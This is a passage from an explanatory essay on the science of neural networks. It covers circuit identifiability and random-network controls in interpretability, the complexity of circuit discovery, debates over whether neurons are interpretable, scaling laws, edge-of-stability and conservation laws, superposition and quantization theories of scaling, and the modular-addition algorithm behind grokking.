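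The analogy is limited because the choice of zero volts exists only on paper, whereas a network actually stores either 2 and 3 or 6 and 1, and training affects the two pairs differently. Each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so the pairs learn at different speeds. (In an idealised form of gradient descent, the rescaling freedom implies a conserved quantity, w² − a².) Weight decay favours 2 and 3, whose squares sum to 13, over 6 and 1, whose squares sum to 37. The weight norm that Liu used to explain grokking is therefore a reasonable observable for studying training, but a poor one for comparing what two finished networks compute.

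The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary too, provided that each neuron keeps its connections. The number of possible orders for the 43,008 neurons in one layer of Apertus has about 180,000 digits. The residual stream is even more arbitrary. In most current transformers, one could rotate all the running vectors together and adjust the weights that read and write them without changing the output. A single coordinate of the residual stream therefore has no special meaning. Neurons can't be mixed in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so an individual neuron is a more natural thing to measure.

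### Two explanations that both fit

Careful choice of observables takes care of arbitrary numbers. But even a researcher who has measured the right quantities may find that two different explanations fit them. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits no other. A network with four neurons is enough to show how identifiability can fail. Suppose it has to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, and its neurons compute

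h₁ = ReLU(A + B)  
h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)  
h₃ = ReLU(A − B)  
h₄ = ReLU(B − A)

The network outputs yes when h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5. Neurons h₁ and h₂ implement "at least one, but not both", and h₃ and h₄ implement "A without B, or B without A". Either pair still gives the right answer for all four possible inputs when the other is deleted. Of the 16 possible subsets of these neurons, six reproduce all of the full network's answers, and two of the six fail if any neuron is removed. A researcher who found one of those two could easily stop looking and miss the other.

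The meaning of a single neuron can be just as ambiguous. Over the four inputs, h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if any value above zero counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

Trained networks show similar ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who trained small networks on Boolean functions, such as the exactly-one rule above, and checked every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from an algorithm and looked for the part of the network that carries it out. Several algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of it. Many incompatible circuits remained even after the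 researchers kept only those that were accurate and as small as possible.

Physicists accept some ambiguity of this kind. They can describe a pendulum with forces or with energies, and they don't worry about which description is true, because both predict the same result for every experiment. The explanations based on the two circuits in the four-neuron network predict different results for some experiments, so we can test them. When A = 1 and B = 1, the network's answer is no. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from a run with A = 1 and B = 0, the total becomes 1 and the answer changes to yes. A researcher who thought that only h₃ and h₄ mattered would have predicted no change. The reverse experiment refutes the explanation that only h₁ and h₂ matter. Both results fit a fuller explanation, in which the network has two routes and either is enough for a yes.

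*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "overdetermination" for cases in which several causes are each sufficient, and recommends more varied interventions as the main remedy. Backup heads in language models, which take over when researchers disable other heads, are a larger-scale example. In that case, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the causes. For methods that only predict, such as a classifier trained on activations, the usual problem is that many different classifiers fit the same data, and the paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation.

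### Explanations of untrained networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small regions, and if a researcher tests 1,000 of them at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests removes the effect.

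An untrained network, with its weights still random, can serve as the dead salmon because it has learned nothing that anyone could explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on 300 sentences from film reviews, using BERT, the transformer from the LEGO experiments, with all its weights randomised. Several components of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. The standard correction removed the correlations, which were weak. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, but even a random network turns different words into different vectors. The classifier can therefore learn which vectors go with bad reviews, although the network itself has not computed whether a review is good or bad.

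Most of the field's main methods have also produced plausible results on random networks. Heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network can look equally plausible after someone randomises the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that re-describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, find features that seem meaningful even in random transformers. Causal methods that match a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm can find a match in a random network if they search flexibly enough.

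The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest average error. In the four-neuron network, both small circuits have an error of zero if the only question is what happens when a researcher deletes everything else. Questions about replaced activations expose both. If several explanations still tie, researchers should report all of them, together with the uncertainty that comes from having tried only some of the possible inputs.

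They should also run the same analysis on networks in which the supposed mechanism can't exist, which may be copies with random weights, copies with one block reset, or partly trained snapshots. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic test. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5 per cent, of scoring higher than all twenty. The paper calls such comparisons a low bar, because the trained network can score higher than every random one even when the finding is only one of many that fit. It also exempts exploratory work, which would include much of the phenomenology that Liu wants.

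Complete access is an advantage here because AI researchers can scramble a network in seconds and compare it with the original. Astronomers cannot make the equivalent comparison, which would require a universe with scrambled laws.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Computing power also limits the search for explanations. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this problem for networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons, which transformers also contain. A typical question is whether some circuit of at most 50 neurons gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one may be much harder. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many such questions are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick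 to check. No method can solve an NP-hard problem quickly in all cases unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. Such problems belong to a higher complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ. Many problems remain hard when the network has few layers or the circuit has to be small, and accepting an approximate answer often doesn't make them easier.

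These results still hold despite a major change in complexity theory. In October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Estimates of the time needed to find a circuit are no longer supported if they assumed this hypothesis. NP-hardness doesn't depend on it, and whether P equals NP is still an open question. The results for restricted networks and small circuits rely on another assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that assumption, but refuting the hypothesis doesn't disprove it.

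Hardness proofs are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Delivery companies plan their routes every morning, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest questions that a computer can answer quickly. One quick method is to go through the neurons in order and delete each one unless doing so breaks the behaviour. This takes one test per neuron and ends with a circuit that works, though perhaps not the smallest. The resulting explanation can also depend on where the search begins. In the four-neuron network, starting from h₁ leaves h₃ and h₄, while starting from h₄ leaves h₁ and h₂.

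### A natural or a formal science?

The hardness proofs belong to formal science, like mathematics, while the advice about random copies and error bars comes from natural science. Interpretability has a claim to both. A trained network is a finite mathematical object, so a claim such as "This circuit gives the same answer as the model on every prompt of 20 tokens" is true or false in the way that a statement about whole numbers is, and no experiment should be necessary to settle it. The four-neuron network has only four inputs, and a researcher can try them all. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so researchers try a few thousand and generalise, as a biologist would. "Empirical mathematics", the phrase from *From Approximation to Emergence*, is therefore a fair description. Researchers who study large models need the natural scientist's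 precautions, even though they can inspect every part of the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer a more philosophical reply to these doubts in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network contains implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, a proposed explanation can be judged by how faithfully it matches what is in the network. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. The last condition excludes explanations that would fit any network, trained or not.

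Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a principle of explanatory optimism, roughly the conjecture that humans can understand the explanations that networks contain. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it holds. They are right to call it a conjecture, because a network could contain an explanation that no person can follow, or one that the evidence does not single out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the second point without rejecting the idea that each network implements one true algorithm, since recovering that algorithm would still require evidence that fits no other. A few complete examples would support the optimists better than further argument. The best known come from small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face.

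### Are neurons legible after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing, as a working hypothesis, that the field had been too pessimistic. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. Cammarata helped establish that view but now thinks researchers misread the evidence.

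The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, a neuron responded to a broader category, such as all cars, instead of a mixture of unrelated things.

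For language models, Cammarata cites two discouraging results from 2023. In a one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A separate project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Of these, about 90 per cent had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Neurons that seem to do several things often started with one and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

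These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and two laboratories could easily disagree about that, so they fall short of the first of the four tests, a measurable quantity. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those groups to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using that description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing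 the neuron. These predictions could have failed, though the 95 per cent figure would be more impressive if the alternatives had been near misses instead of random text. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

Another group, inneratom-ai (2026), checked in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* whether the result about weak activations holds more widely. It counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Both groups could be right, since each neuron may have a simple description even though larger models need more neurons for each token.

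Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, because superposition in both places would create too much interference. If so, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still have to untangle the vectors that carry information between them.

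Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is about how a whole model works, so it doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, which is about what single neurons respond to.

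The microprocessor suggests that knowing every part can fall far short of understanding the whole. Every transistor on the chip is a switch whose behaviour can be described in a sentence, but knowing this did not lead Jonas and Kording to the adders. A neuron that responds to stories about the Titanic is much more informative than a transistor, but someone still has to explain how it works with thousands of others, and Cammarata agrees that how much such combinations matter is an open question. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tried. The predictions that Tigges and colleagues report, however, are about individual neurons.

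## Do networks obey simple quantitative laws?

Researchers can study a network by describing its neurons one by one or by looking for laws in totals and averages, as chemists did with the pressure of a gas long before anyone could count its molecules. Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that enough such laws now exist to show that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way.

Simon and colleagues call the theory learning mechanics because it treats training as motion. The weights are the network's position, the gradient acts as the force on it, and training settles where the forces balance. The theory would cover the course of training, the final weights, the hidden representations and the network's performance, but only in aggregate. Like the physicists' calculations of the 1980s, it would predict what typical networks do. They hope it will spare engineers much of their trial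 and error and show regulators and safety researchers which quantities matter.

Their evidence is of five kinds: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and behaviour common to very different networks. The solvable cases include deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. These learn the strongest correlations between input and output first, much as ordinary networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Theorists can also explain why doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step often barely changes the path of training, and they have helped engineers carry training settings over from small models to large ones. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random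 noise.

Theorists assume infinite width much as physicists assume an infinite number of molecules to derive the ideal gas law. Studying this limit led them to distinguish two training regimes, lazy and rich, that also occur in finite networks. Networks learn features only in the rich regime. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. Multiplying the larger network's output by 30 makes training lazy, so its weights barely change even though the loss falls. With a multiplier of 0.1, training is rich, and the weights grow and line up with those of the three neurons.

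Much of this concerns idealised networks, and Simon and colleagues expect that building up to large language models will be "a heavy lift". The empirical laws are easier to judge because several involve only a little algebra.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its computing budget. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out of the count the tables that turn tokens into vectors. When data was plentiful, the loss followed

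L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84. Ten times as many weights therefore cut the loss by about 16 per cent. Going from 150 million weights to 1.5 billion, for example, lowers it from 2.74 to 2.30. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

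The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large models, because the loss would approach zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after one of the team's models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. The exponents are much larger than before. A re-analysis of the Chinchilla data put the exponent for model size at about 0.35. Part of the difference comes from E, because a curve that levels off at a nonzero loss looks shallower unless that loss is subtracted.

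The two teams also disagreed about how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power. With ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.4 times as large, and Hoffmann and colleagues about 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the disagreement to the Kaplan study's small models and its way of counting weights, so even the size of a network needs a careful definition before laboratories can agree on a law.

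The Chinchilla formula is also only approximate, and six years after the first scaling law, researchers are still revising the law's form as well as its constants. The formula adds a term for size to a term for data, which implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) checked this on two large sets of training runs and found that size and data reinforce each other. They corrected the formula by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding the floor. When they predicted the loss of runs much larger than those used for the fit, the correction reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on their own set of runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on the other set.

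What the field lacks most is a derivation. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings from the data and the architecture. For one exponent, the one for data, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made a start. Two tokens in a text are less correlated the further apart they are, and the correlation falls roughly as 1/n^c, where n is the distance between them. In a dataset of D tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√D. A model can therefore learn only from correlations stronger than that, which reach back a distance of

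n* = D^(1/(2c))

As the number n of known preceding tokens grows, uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor, and the gap above the floor shrinks as 1/n^u. If the model makes good use of all the text within its reach, its loss above the floor should fall as 1/D^(u/(2c)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and got u = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives a predicted scaling exponent of 0.185. The prediction for a collection of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Transformers trained on each dataset agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, without any parameters adjusted to fit the curves. The measurement of u did rely on the losses of trained networks, although several architectures gave the same value. A larger limitation is that the models in these experiments could make use of only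 a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and take in more than 100,000 at a time.

### The edge of stability

The next law concerns the shape of the loss around the current weights. Take a single weight w whose loss is a parabola, L = ½sw², where s is the curvature. The slope is sw, so with a learning rate η one step of gradient descent gives

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

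Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate and s is the curvature of the loss. The weight approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires s < 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but lands half as far away each time. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

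A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures to classify small photographs, using all the examples at each step. At every learning rate η they tried, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there or just above. Training didn't diverge, even though one might expect it to work only while the sharpness stays below 2/η. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

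A loss with two weights shows what can prevent the explosion. Let L = ½sx², where both x and the curvature s are weights. The slope of L with respect to s is ½x², which is never negative, so every step lowers s by ηx²/2. While s is above 200, x swings more and more widely, which lowers s faster. Once s drops below 200, the swings die away. In real networks, something keeps pushing the sharpness back up, and the two effects balance near 2/η. Damian and colleagues developed a general version of this argument in 2022.

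Cohen and colleagues then described the whole path of training in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). According to Simon and colleagues, the paper splits the path into a smooth average and the oscillations around it. The average path goes downhill on the loss plus a sharpness penalty, whose form and strength depend on the training settings. The theory's predictions closely match experiments on realistic networks, unlike those of most theories of deep learning. But the match is for training on all the examples at once, and theorists have yet to extend the theory fully to the small random batches that most training uses. They also lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

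### Conservation laws

Some quantities don't change at all during idealised training. As the earlier rescaling example implies, the loss for the neuron a · ReLU(wx) is the same for any positive number c:

L(cw, a/c) = L(w, a)

If c is only slightly above 1, w grows by a small percentage and a shrinks by the same percentage. Because the loss does not change, the two effects must cancel:

w · ∂L/∂w − a · ∂L/∂a = 0

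Continuous gradient descent is an idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which each weight moves at a speed equal to minus its slope. It follows that

d(w² − a²)/dt = 2w · dw/dt − 2a · da/dt = −2(w · ∂L/∂w − a · ∂L/∂a) = 0

and w² − a² keeps its starting value throughout training. Suppose the task requires the product wa to be 12. A neuron that starts at w = 2 and a = 3 ends at about 3.12 and 3.84, while one that starts at 6 and 1 ends at about 6.22 and 1.93. Both compute the same function, and both keep the imbalance they began with.

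In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that continuous symmetries of a physical system lead to conserved quantities. Energy is conserved, for example, because the laws of physics do not change over time. The same principle applies to neural networks, with rescaling as the symmetry. Simon and colleagues list further cases in the attention heads and normalisation layers of modern networks.

Actual training takes finite steps, so the law is only approximately true. In the first step of the earlier two-neuron example, with a learning rate of 0.05, the difference between the squared weights went from −0.75 to −0.63. This change is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so a rate of 0.005 would have made it a hundred times smaller. Weight decay also breaks the law by steadily shrinking the difference towards zero.

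### Laws about activations

Neural collapse is one of two regularities that come closer to describing what happens inside a network. It occurs late in the training of a network that sorts inputs into classes. In the last hidden layer, the activation vectors for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages end up equally far apart. The averages form an equilateral triangle when there are three classes and a regular tetrahedron when there are four. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss when training includes a little weight decay.

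The other regularity is a law that Hangfeng He and Weijie Su found in language models. By one measure, the error in predicting the next token shrinks by a roughly constant factor from each layer to the next. If every layer left 90 per cent of the error, for instance, ten layers would leave 35 per cent.

All of these laws describe measurable quantities and have a short formula or a simple shape. They differ more on the other two tests.

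| Law | Derivation from lower-level facts | Advance prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | None that works across realistic settings | The loss of larger runs, often to within a few per cent |
| Edge of stability | Explains the threshold, but not why sharpness rises to it | The average path of training on all examples at once |
| Conservation laws | Complete for continuous gradient descent | Exact in the ideal case, with a calculable drift in practice |
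| Neural collapse | From the loss and weight decay | The pattern came first and the explanation later |

Scaling laws describe the total loss, while the edge of stability and the conservation laws describe the course of training. None of them can show whether a model has a feature for French, or which circuit completes a sentence about the Colosseum. The conservation laws are the most completely derived but the furthest from such questions, since w² − a² can differ between two neurons that compute the same thing. Neural collapse does describe activations, but the triangle is the same whether the three classes are three kinds of animal or three kinds of cloud. He and Su's law gives the rate at which a prediction improves from layer to layer but doesn't identify what any layer contributes. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions of meaning by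 itself.

### Superposition as a cause of scaling

Superposition may connect the two subjects, because it concerns what a model represents and could also explain why larger models have a lower loss. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this idea. (Yizhou Liu is the first author. The second is Ziming Liu, who argues for a "physics of AI".)

Their toy model, adapted from one by Anthropic, takes in a list of n numbers, one for each feature, most of them zero. It compresses the list into a vector of m numbers, with m much smaller than n, then tries to reconstruct the original, with squared error as the loss. Here m stands for a language model's width, the number of entries in its residual-stream vectors. Some features occur more often than others, as words do. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition with a modified form of weight decay.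 Ordinary decay left only the most frequent features with their own directions in the m-dimensional space, while a reversed version pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so that the vectors had to overlap.

With little superposition, the loss comes from the features that the model leaves out, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^q, with q above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(q−1), where m is the model's width. For q = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

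With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between arrows. For ν arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is always at least

(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))

Three arrows in a plane give 1/4, the square of the −0.5 reading in the earlier example. When there are many more arrows than dimensions, the expression approaches 1/m. The loss should therefore be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it. In the toy model this held when feature frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or fell in a straight line. It failed only when a few features were overwhelmingly common, and the loss then fell faster.

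Liu and colleagues then tested four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, whose vector was the token's row in the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-token scores. The average squared overlap between these feature vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After allowing for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, they found that the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are near 1, but about two margins of error below it.

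This result does fairly well on the four tests. Overlap is measurable, the law is very simple, and the exponent follows from geometry. But Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy model rigorously, and they predicted a pattern in models that already existed, which is more like Newton deriving Kepler's laws than Halley predicting a comet's return. Wider language models are also usually deeper, so part of the measured improvement may come from depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, suggests testing more directly whether interference between features predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. Cammarata's evidence that single neurons have simple meanings is a weaker objection, because the theory needs superposition only in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects it too.

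Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument to depth and data. They propose that the loss above its floor is a sum of three terms, proportional to 1/width, 1/depth and 1/D^(1/3). For the depth term, they assume that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. They attribute the data term to the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The number of weights, N, is roughly proportional to width² × depth. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, width and depth both increase as N^(1/3), so the loss falls as 1/N^(1/3). This exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.35 from the Chinchilla data. The data exponent for the same models is 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in the re-analysis, on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore propose that the exponents are the same in all current language models and that the training data changes only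 the coefficients, an idea they call universality, after the term in physics.

This contradicts the derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues, in which the data exponent depends on the text. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right, with the statistics of language governing early training and their own mechanism governing later training. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives Liu and Gore some support, because its experiments produced power laws from random walks on graphs, where the data contained none. A cleaner test, which nobody has done yet, would be to train large models on texts with different statistics and see whether the exponent changes.

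### Knowledge in discrete pieces

A second theory links scaling more directly to what a model contains. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a list, which they call quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

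Smooth scaling follows from these assumptions. Suppose the k-th quantum has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model that has learned the first n quanta still fails wherever a prediction requires one of the others, and the sum of their frequencies is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss above its floor falls as 1/N^α. The mathematics is the same as for a toy model with little superposition, so the two theories, both of which Ziming Liu worked on, are competing explanations of the same scaling.

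Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset for which the assumptions hold. It contained 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. As network size increased, individual puzzles went abruptly from unsolved to solved, while the average loss over all puzzles fell smoothly along a power law.

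The evidence is thinner for real language models. The loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping at one, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many quanta. The team left out the largest of seven Pythia models because it didn't fit the trend. Across the other six, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should then fall with a slope of −1.083 on a logarithmic plot. To look for quanta, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and computed the gradient of the loss on each one with respect to the model's weights. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same parts to predict them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, and the team put the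 uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

Later work only partly supports the theory. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory can predict the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of the quanta from a model of how data clusters, so the theory no longer has to assume it, but the paper also suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

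Michaud and colleagues write that, if the theory is true, understanding a network comes down to listing its quanta. The length of that list depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.083, about 2,400 quanta would account for half of all uses, but it would take some 600 billion to account for 90 per cent. With 0.35, the Chinchilla value that allows for a floor, about 400 would account for 90 per cent. The measured slope of −1.24 is compatible with either exponent, so nobody can yet tell whether the list would fill a few pages or be too long for anyone to read. The groups of tokens are also only examples of skills, and Michaud and colleagues point out that someone would still have to work out how the network carries out each skill.

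## Has any network been explained completely?

Physicists learned to trust quantum mechanics partly because the hydrogen atom, with one proton and one electron, is simple enough to solve exactly, and they could compare the solution with the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. The closest counterpart in interpretability is a small network trained to add numbers modulo a prime. Sums modulo p wrap round when they reach p, as hours do on a clock face, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

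Interest in these networks began with the discovery of grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation, such as division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about numerical order. In their best-known run, which used half the table for training, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the other half right. They also found that the delay grows steeply as data becomes scarce. For one operation, removing 1 per cent of the training data increased the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent.

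### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The network turns each number into an angle. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The algorithm then has four steps:

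1. The embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, represents a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
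4. The network repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1. Each unit is a seventh of a circle, or 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for the first angle, and −0.22 and −0.97 for the second. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which belong to an angle of 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The candidates then score as follows:

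| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to put 1 ahead, but 0 and 2 are close behind. Other frequencies also give the right answer the highest score, but they rank the wrong answers differently, so adding them widens the lead. Adding frequencies matters far more with 113 candidates, where a single frequency separates the best answer from the runner-up by only 0.0015. The network in the experiment used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

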